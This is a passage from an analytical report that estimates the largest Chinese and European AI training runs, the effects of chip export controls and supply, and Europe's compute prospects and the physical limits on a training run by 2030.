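Growth slowed partly because model designs changed. Qwen2.5-72B used all its parameters for every token, while the later models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of theirs and so need less computation for their size. Chinese developers also had reasons to economise. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company could not afford just to add compute, so it focused on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). According to GenAI Assembling's summary of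 K3's technical report, Moonshot's researchers think that open developers had expanded reinforcement learning quickly but neglected pre-training, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless they scaled up both. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. Moonshot also says K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, so effective compute rose by more than the FLOP count.

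The table may miss the largest runs, because ByteDance and Alibaba do not publish the inputs for their leading closed models. If ByteDance had kept to the 3.1× annual growth rate after Doubao-pro, it would have reached about 2.4×10^26 FLOP by late 2026, far more than any disclosed Chinese run. A reasonable range for the largest Chinese run as of December 2026, disclosed or not, is 3×10^25 to 1×10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 5×10^25. The low end assumes a modest increase on Doubao-pro, and the high end assumes two years of growth at 2.0× a year. Like the American range of 1×10^27 to 2.5×10^27, this is a judgement based on little evidence.

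| Comparison | American lead | Years since an American run was that size | Years China needs at 2.9× per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend lines, January 2025 (China and the rest of the world) | 8× | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Published estimates, December 2026 | 20× | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Central estimates with undisclosed runs, December 2026 | about 30× | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The ratio in the last row could be anywhere from 10× to 80×. Extending Epoch AI's two trend lines to December 2026 gives 22×, which is close to the published ratio, but the match is partly accidental because both published records are old. The gap is much narrower in capability tests, where Epoch AI estimates that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

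### Which American chips Chinese companies can get

The maximum size of Chinese training runs depends mainly on access to chips. Chinese companies buy the Nvidia chips that the US government allows, rent others abroad, buy smuggled ones, or use chips designed in China.

The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. A year later, the government tightened the rules to cover those chips too. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the 2023 rules also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

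The US then loosened its policy on direct sales. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The following month, the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reported. Sales of Nvidia's best chips remained barred. According to congressional committee licensing data cited by Reuters, the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

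Licensed chips did not necessarily reach China. In January 2026, Chinese officials told companies to buy H200s only in special circumstances, such as for university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists protecting domestic chipmakers and bargaining with Washington as possible motives. Chinese firms had already ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock.

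These sales matter because older Nvidia chips can still support very large runs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that Chinese laboratories with access to the H100 and H200 generation could build training systems as capable as American ones for about 50 per cent more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

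Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet without importing them. A training run on these rented chips still counts as Chinese. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute.

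In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to end this. Foreign companies with Nvidia hardware now need a licence before they lease significant computing power to Chinese companies, and those with existing contracts have until February 2027 to get one or drop the customer. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German market report, puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. A 100-day run on that many chips would reach only about 2×10^24 FLOP, so a rented cluster small enough to avoid the rule would need more than a year for a run like V4-Pro's. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

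The rule exempts computing for some commercial purposes, such as recommendation systems in online shops. That may leave a loophole, since a cluster used for recommendations can also train language models. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Mint that the rule would be a big change even with half-hearted enforcement. According to the German report, several Chinese laboratories are lengthening their release cycles from six months to a year or more.

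Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people smuggle computers containing the company's chips.

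The median estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies a Chinese stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress expected only 1.7 million by the end of 2026. The two counts probably differ in how they include smuggled and rented chips, and neither is precise enough to show how much the stock grew in 2026.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei produces about four-fifths of the AI computing capacity that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Because the chips are slower than Nvidia's, the 2026 total is only 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent as large.

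David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, so this is roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

Two manufacturing problems keep Huawei's output low. Its main chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's latest chips. The second problem is that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

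Memory is the tighter limit for now. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The breakdown of Huawei's output for that year shows how much it still depends on such sources:

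| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, or HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei designed the chips in the top row to process users' prompts, a task that needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answers. Only about one chip in six contains Chinese HBM. Once the stockpile runs out, output will depend on how fast the memory maker CXMT can expand and how much HBM Huawei can smuggle. Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba, will compete for the same supply.

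The published forecasts measure different things, so they cannot form a single series:

| Year | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | China gains access to 1.3 million more H100-equivalents | Institute for Progress |
| 2028 | Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents, using only Chinese HBM | Epoch AI |
| 2028 | Huawei makes about 11 million, if it also smuggles ten times as much HBM | Epoch AI |
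| 2030 | Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, on optimistic assumptions | Epoch AI |
| 2031 | China holds about 15 per cent of world AI compute, measured in gigawatts | Europe 2031 |

The 2027 forecast was made before the November rule. About half of the forecast gain was to come from remote access, so full enforcement of the rule would leave roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausible because it would require more than $40 billion worth of memory.

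The 2030 figure assumes that Chinese memory makers devote 18 times as much production to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei's output would have to grow three- to fourfold in both 2029 and 2030. Its 2030 output would still be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which would partly make up for SMIC's larger transistors, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

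### Why China has 11 per cent of the power but 5 per cent of the compute

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that China has 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute when measured in gigawatts, but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. The shares differ because Chinese chips do less computation per unit of electricity.

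According to figures that Blablová and Rahman collected, Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 940 billion operations per joule at 16-bit precision, compared with 1,413 billion for Nvidia's H100 and 2,250 billion for its newer B200. The B200 is therefore 2.4 times as efficient as the 910B. China's 11.5 per cent share is 2.3 times its 5 per cent share, which is almost the same factor, though China's stock also contains many Nvidia chips.

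Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the same pattern. It provides 81,000 H100-equivalents with 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 480 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). xAI's first Colossus site achieved about 670 per megawatt with chips that Nvidia has since replaced. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have twice as much power by early 2028 but only 1.7 times as much computing capacity.

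The share in H100-equivalents is the relevant one for training compute, but it is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. A Chinese stock of 2 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million sold worldwide also gives 10 per cent. Excluding the 660,000 smuggled ones would reduce the share to about 7 per cent, so different treatment of smuggling could explain much of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent.

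### Will chip supply keep Chinese runs small?

Blablová and Rahman expect the cost of scaling up to put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. When K3 became popular, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them.

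On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would give 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's output in 2026. Some advocates of export controls overstate how far Huawei is behind. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, argues that even with such an increase Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027.

Huang has argued that China will win anyway. After Washington blocked a slower version of a newer chip in November 2025, he cited China's lighter regulation and the subsidies that make electricity cheap enough for its companies to run inefficient chips, The Decoder reported in *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, but he was right that cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run. At Horinger's efficiency, a million H100-equivalents would need about 2.1 gigawatts.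 Cheap power doesn't help Huawei make more chips, though. It would matter more if American companies ran short of electricity while Chinese chip production rose steeply, and Epoch AI's optimistic case puts that rise in production at the end of the decade.

Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues that comparisons of single chips miss China's real strength, because Huawei can compensate for weak chips by joining many of them with fast optical links, shared memory and better software. Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 linked chips in late 2026, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. Epoch AI agrees that this is where Huawei competes best, but notes that data moves more slowly between distant parts of such a large system. Better links raise utilisation, but even raising it from a typical 35 per cent to 100 per cent would less than triple a cluster's output, too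 little to close the roughly 25-fold gap in chip production.

The export controls may be speeding up China's progress. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were beginning to power training as well as everyday use. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China is trying to localise almost every part of its semiconductor supply chain. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which developers who cannot get Nvidia chips find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers can then train on Huawei's chips.

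Evidence that Chinese chips can support large training runs is mixed so far. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a run. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If each accelerator had half the speed of an H100, that cluster could perform about 7.5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, three times Doubao-pro's total. Meituan may have used the cluster for much less time, however.

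State coordination could increase the size of China's largest training runs faster than new chip factories could. A 100-day run the size of Doubao-pro's needs about 8,300 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 per cent of a Chinese stock of 2 million. Grok 4's training run needed about 1.2 per cent of the American stock. But China's chips are spread across dozens of developers, and Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai.

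If the government gathered a tenth of the national stock, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, for one project, it could perform 6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4 used. Horinger alone could perform 2.4×10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation. The government would have to spread a national run across many sites or move the chips to one, and combining Ascend and Nvidia chips would further complicate the software. The project would also take computing capacity from the companies whose competition has produced China's best models.

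## How large are the biggest European runs, and what could Europe train by 2030?

The largest European training run with a published estimate produced Mistral Large 2, which the Paris company Mistral released in July 2024. Epoch AI puts it at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, the same as GPT-4, which was released sixteen months earlier. That is a twenty-fourth of the estimate for Grok 4 and slightly less than the 2.5×10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Epoch AI more roughly estimates 3.6×10^25 for another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus. Mistral has since released two models with far more parameters, but neither clearly used more training compute.

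The table lists Europe's largest known runs since 2024 and adds Soofi S, a publicly funded German model, for comparison. All the figures are estimates.

| Date | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Mistral | 1.1×10^25 | Epoch AI, from training cost |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1×10^25 | Epoch AI, from cluster details and benchmark scores |
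| September 2025 | Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 6.3×10^24 | Calculated from parameters and tokens |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 8×10^24 | Calculated from chips and an assumed duration |
| May 2026 (end of run) | Soofi S | German consortium | 5×10^23 | Calculated from parameters and tokens |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.3×10^25 | Calculated from chips and duration |

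### Working out Mistral's totals

Mistral publishes the parameters of its models but not the number of training tokens. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it does not communicate about its training datasets. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they need only give broad size ranges. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model than Mistral Large 3, Mistral selected the highest range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". The same answer for Large 3 would show only that its training took more than 2.5×10^24 FLOP.

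The hardware formula works better. Mistral (2025) trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Mistral did not say how long training took, but leading runs usually last two to four months. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run of that length would have used 5.4×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token, so this range corresponds to 22 to 44 trillion training tokens. That is plausible, since Chinese developers reported between 15 and 36 trillion for their 2025 models. The table uses a figure near the middle of the FLOP range.

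Mistral trained Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) rounds the number of chips to 4,000 and gives the training time as roughly two months. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to about 9,500 H100s. In 60 days at 35 per cent utilisation, it could perform 1.7×10^25 FLOP.

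That is probably a little high, because it implies 58 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also has 49 billion active parameters, and training it on 32 trillion tokens took 9.4×10^24 FLOP. A third figure comes from Soofi S, whose developers disclosed enough to calculate the speed they achieved on similar chips. At that speed, Mistral's cluster would have performed 1.1×10^25 FLOP in 60 days. The table's 1.3×10^25 is the midpoint between the lowest and highest of these three figures.

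None of these estimates includes the further three weeks of reinforcement learning that Mistral did between the preview on 6 October and the release of the model's weights later that month. If every chip had run it at full training speed, the highest estimate would rise to 2.3×10^25 FLOP. The actual increase was probably much smaller, because Mistral was also serving the preview from the same data centres, and reinforcement learning usually achieves lower utilisation.

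The published figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for Large 2 may be too high. The model uses all 123 billion of its parameters for every token, so that figure would mean about 28 trillion training tokens. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 two months later. With 18 trillion tokens, Large 2 would have taken 1.3×10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Large 4.

The largest European run as of December 2026 therefore used between 1×10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP, with a central estimate of 2×10^25. A much larger undisclosed run is unlikely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, so no other European developer has released a better one. The central estimates for the largest American and Chinese runs, which include undisclosed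 runs, are about 80 times and 2.5 times the European estimate, respectively.

### How much smaller are the public projects?

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe Soofi S in unusual detail. The German economics ministry paid for it, and researchers from universities, institutes and companies trained it in Deutsche Telekom's Munich data centre between 24 March and 13 May 2026. The model has about 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion of them for each token. Its training covered 26.68 trillion tokens, as many as a leading model might use, so the total is small only because the active part of the model is small:

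6 × (3.2×10^9) × (26.68×10^12) ≈ 5.1×10^23 FLOP

The run used about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and a fortieth as much as Mistral Large 2. It took about 253,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s, an average of 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or roughly a quarter of the B200's 16-bit peak. The run lasted seven weeks. The team had up to 512 chips, and running all of them without interruption would have taken three weeks.

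Switzerland's Apertus 70B is the larger public project. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. They trained all 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the European record. A public body can therefore use nearly as much training compute as Mistral, to within a factor of a few, mainly because Mistral's runs are also small by American standards.

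### Why Europe has no useful growth factor

Epoch AI fitted its trend lines to 49 models for China and 60 for the rest of the world. The only comparable series for Europe consists of four Mistral Large models. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their estimated training compute implies that compute changed by a factor of 0.9 per year, a slight decline, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.5 to 1.7. This interval reflects only the scatter of the four points, not the errors in the estimates.

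Almost any growth factor can be obtained by choosing which models to compare. Training compute grew at nearly 5× per year between Mistral Large and Large 2, fell between Large 2 and Large 3, and grew at 1.8× per year between Large 3 and Large 4. A trend line starting with the small models Mistral made in 2023, the year it was founded, would be much steeper because it would reflect a start-up getting its first big clusters.

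Part of the apparent standstill comes from Mistral's switch to mixtures of experts after Large 2, a change that also slowed the growth of Chinese runs. Mistral also had few chips. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net (*Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*) that the cluster for Large 4 was a half to a third the size of those at most Chinese laboratories. The number of chips Europe will have is a better guide to the size of its future runs than a trend line through four data points.

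### What if Google DeepMind counted as European?

If the runs of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, counted as European, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0×10^25 FLOP) would have given Europe the world record from December 2023 until xAI released Grok-3 fourteen months later. It would still be the largest European run with a published figure, with 2.4 times the compute of Mistral Large 2.

If Google DeepMind's models counted as European, the true European record would probably be far higher. Epoch AI gives no figures for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google has enough chips to train near the American frontier. Europe's largest runs would also grow 5× per year, the rate Epoch AI found for Google DeepMind's largest models, instead of staying roughly flat.

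This version of the record would be a poor measure of what Europe can train with its own resources. If Alphabet moved the Gemini work to California, the European record would fall back to Mistral's level, even though European companies and governments would have as many chips as before.

### How much could all of Europe's chips do together?

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026. The United States had roughly 1.4 million. If one developer had used the whole European stock for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, it could have performed:

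123,000 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.35 × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 3.7×10^26 FLOP

That is about three-quarters of the estimate for Grok 4, a run that one American company had completed the year before. Matching it would have taken all the European capacity that RAND counted 136 days.

The table extends the calculation to the study's figures for 2030, which for Europe include all confirmed and likely planned capacity.

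| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, start of 2026 | 123,000 | 1.4 million |
| Calculated FLOP in 100 days | 3.7×10^26 | 4.2×10^27 |
| H100-equivalents by 2030 | 3.2 million | at least 19.4 million |
| Calculated FLOP in 100 days | 9.6×10^27 | at least 5.8×10^28 |

On these figures, Europe's capacity grows 26-fold and America's about 14-fold, so the American lead shrinks from 11× to 6×. The comparison favors Europe because the American figure for 2030 is a minimum, while the European one assumes that every likely project goes ahead.

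RAND's figures for 2026 are also much lower than other estimates. Epoch AI's sales data imply that the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, ten times RAND's figure, and three American sites together held about a million. RAND probably counted only large data centres with known capacities. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent. Five per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide would be about a million, which could perform 3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But many of the extra chips would be in small installations or serving customers, so RAND's lower figure is closer to what a single training project might assemble.

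Even that would be hard to assemble. The 123,000 H100-equivalents are spread across clusters that have many different owners and are each too small for a frontier run. If the count includes all chips located in Europe, some of those owners are American cloud companies. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele suggest distributed training, which links data centres in different places to train one model. This would let Europe pool its existing chips but would not add any.

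### What holds Europe back?

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele attribute Europe's lag mainly to a lack of capital, and Mistral's fundraising supports their view. In September 2026 the company raised about $3.4 billion at a valuation of about $24 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI con cui l'Europa sfida USA* reported that Samsung led this Series D round and that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, had led the previous one. Few European technology companies have ever raised so much, but Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, so Mistral's whole round would have covered about a month of that spending.

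It also takes a long time to turn funding into training compute. Mistral bought the chips for Large 4 with its second funding round, raised in 2024. Lample told Journal du Net in October 2026 that the company was still a few weeks away from receiving the computing capacity it had bought with its third round, raised in September 2025. If the latest round takes as long, its chips will arrive in late 2027 and the first large model to use them will follow in 2028.

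Power has not yet limited Mistral's largest run. The Large 4 cluster draws about 10 megawatts, a thirtieth of what xAI's first Colossus site drew in March 2025. Electricity is much more expensive in Europe than in the United States, as Negele and colleagues point out, but its price has only a modest effect on the cost of a run. At an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour, two months at 10 megawatts would cost about €1.4 million. If the 3,800 chips cost $60,000 each and last five years, using them for the same two months would cost nearly $8 million.

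Getting a large grid connection at all is the more serious problem. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs roughly 100 to 160 megawatts, and a site like Amazon's New Carlisle needs more than a gigawatt. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele found that Europe builds power infrastructure slowly and lacks single sites with enough power for frontier training. Utilities are more willing to supply several small sites than one that needs several gigawatts, and developers can apply for small connections in several countries at once. This makes capacity easier to add, but also more likely to be spread across several sites.

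Governments can make the fragmentation worse because each wants a data centre on its own territory. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele argue that a distributed network would be politically easier, because more countries would benefit and the EU could build on EuroHPC, the body through which member states already buy supercomputers together. They also want the EU to harmonise permits and grid-connection procedures and to approve candidate sites in advance.

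A European developer with enough money could avoid the local shortages by renting chips in the United States, but it would then depend on American policy. The Future Society, a policy organisation, cites a June 2026 US order that made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its two most capable models days after their release. It warns that Europe has no guarantee of keeping its access to rented compute or chips.

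### What Mistral plans to build

Mistral's next cluster should be several times as large as the one it used for Large 4. According to IntuitionLabs, a technology consultancy, the company borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips near Paris, and made a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. The Paris chips are equivalent to about 34,500 H100s. In 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, they could perform 1.0×10^26 FLOP, five times the current European record.

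At the same price per chip, the $3.4 billion from Mistral's latest funding round would buy about 57,000 more chips. Those could perform 4.2×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a little less than Grok 4's total. Mistral will not spend all of the money on chips, but it can borrow against the ones it buys, as it did for Paris.

Mistral's larger aim is to build up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) proposes to finance this through multi-year commitments from large companies to buy capacity. The companies receive "European Compute Units", which they can spend on any of Mistral's computing services. The chief executives of ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the travel-technology company Amadeus endorsed the plan, as did the head of the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts.

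New Carlisle has about 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and Mistral's Large 4 cluster has about 950,000 per gigawatt. A gigawatt would therefore support a 100-day run of 1.9×10^27 to 2.8×10^27 FLOP if Mistral used all of it for one model. Chips installed in 2029 or 2030 should provide more compute per gigawatt. But customers are paying for much of the capacity, so Mistral would have to train its own models on what remains.

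### Who would use the AI gigafactories?

*Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) examines the EU's own construction programme. The programme consists of 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, for researchers and smaller companies, and five "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each, for training and running frontier models. A €20 billion fund is to pay about a third of the gigafactories' construction costs.

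A gigafactory of the minimum size could perform 3.0×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That would be fifteen times the current European record, but xAI had a cluster of that size in Memphis in July 2024. The budget suggests that the sites could be larger. If the €20 billion covers a third of the cost, the total is €60 billion, or €12 billion per site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, €12 billion would buy about 280,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 8×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

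Sieker doubts that the gigafactories will find their intended customers. American companies usually build clusters of this size for their own laboratory or for an "anchor customer", a developer that agrees to take most of the capacity. Only the leading AI laboratories need that much, and Europe has one, Mistral. It had trained two of the 36 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP by October 2025, while American laboratories had trained 28. It is therefore very unlikely that five sites will each find an anchor customer. Mistral's own building plans have since strengthened this objection, because they are turning it from the most obvious customer into a competitor that sells capacity to the same European companies.

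The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, adds that governments may push AI on public bodies just to fill the data centres. It also worries that taxpayers will bear the cost of chips that go out of date. It cites a forecast by the asset manager Brookfield that operators will phase out H100s and H200s by 2028. A half-empty gigafactory would lose much of its value before demand caught up.

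The case for building first is that Europe has few large customers partly because it has little compute. According to Sieker, the European Commission regards compute as the decisive cause of Europe's lag, though he also blames a shortage of AI specialists and tighter rules on training data. Mistral's experience gives the Commission's view some support. Lample admits that the company could not release models more often because it lacked computing capacity, so the one European laboratory able to use more chips clearly wanted them. This is a good argument for one or two large sites but a weak one for five, since more chips for Mistral would not create four other laboratories.

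Sieker proposes to address the lack of demand by filling the sites with many smaller users, such as companies, start-ups and universities, and offering them software and technical support as well as chips. That could make the gigafactories worth building, but it would do little to increase the size of Europe's largest run, because a site that serves hundreds of customers cannot easily give one of them every chip for three months.

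### What could Europe train by 2030?

The table compares the European options, again for 100-day runs at 35 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. All the totals are calculations.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Large 4 cluster | 9,500 | 2.8×10^25 |
| One AI factory at its maximum size | 25,000 | 7.5×10^25 |
| Mistral's new chips near Paris | 34,500 | 1.0×10^26 |
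| One gigafactory at its minimum size | 100,000 | 3.0×10^26 |
| Five gigafactories at minimum size, linked | 500,000 | 1.5×10^27 |
| Mistral's full gigawatt | 640,000 to 950,000 | 1.9×10^27 to 2.8×10^27 |

The cluster for Large 4 equalled about 8 per cent of the European stock that RAND counted at the beginning of 2026. RAND expects that stock to reach 3.2 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Europe's leading developer could again use 8 per cent of it, the developer would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Mistral would reach the same total with roughly a third of the gigawatt of capacity it plans.

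A reasonable range for the largest European run by the end of 2030 is 3×10^26 to 3×10^27 FLOP, with a central estimate of 7×10^26. Europe could reach the lower end with just one gigafactory, or if Mistral completes about a sixth of its plans. Reaching the upper end would require using the whole gigawatt for one model, or a political decision to pool chips across borders. The European record would have to grow 2.4× per year from 2×10^25 FLOP in December 2026 to reach the central estimate, after two years of barely growing. At that rate, Europe would pass Grok 4's training compute about five years after xAI reached it.

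## What physical limits apply to a training run in 2030?

Europe's largest run in 2030 will depend mainly on how many chips one developer can pay for. The richest American developers can pay for far more, so the supply of electricity, chips and data is more likely to limit them. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a run each of these would allow and also examined latency, the minimum time that successive training steps need. It concluded that a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's total and 400 times Grok 4's.

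| Constraint | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

The ranges are 80 per cent intervals for what suppliers could provide to runs lasting two to nine months. They don't cover whether anyone will pay for it.

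### From gigawatts to FLOP

An H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, so each chip needs about 1,700 watts of data centre capacity. Epoch AI expected the same capacity to support larger training runs by 2030, for three reasons. Chips would perform four times as many operations per watt, because efficiency had been improving by 1.28× per year. Developers would train in 8-bit format, which doubles the speed, and runs would last longer.

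Take a campus of 5 gigawatts, the size that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly considering in 2024. The first step is to find how many H100s it could power:

(5×10^9 watts) ÷ (1,700 watts) ≈ 2.94 million

An H100 has an 8-bit peak of about 2×10^15 FLOP/s. With chips four times as efficient, the same power gives a total peak speed of:

(2.94×10^6) × (2×10^15) × 4 ≈ 2.35×10^22 FLOP/s

At 35 per cent utilisation, 100 days of training then gives:

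(2.35×10^22) × 0.35 × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 7.1×10^28 FLOP

A 300-day run would reach 2.1×10^29 FLOP. Both results agree with Epoch AI's figures for such a campus. The campus would hold the equivalent of 11.8 million H100s, about eight times as many as Colossus 2.

A developer can draw on more power by linking several sites. Epoch AI estimated that American data centres of all kinds had about 40 gigawatts of capacity and could have 90 by 2030. Non-AI uses such as websites and cloud storage would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. Given the uncertainty about growth rates, the estimate ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

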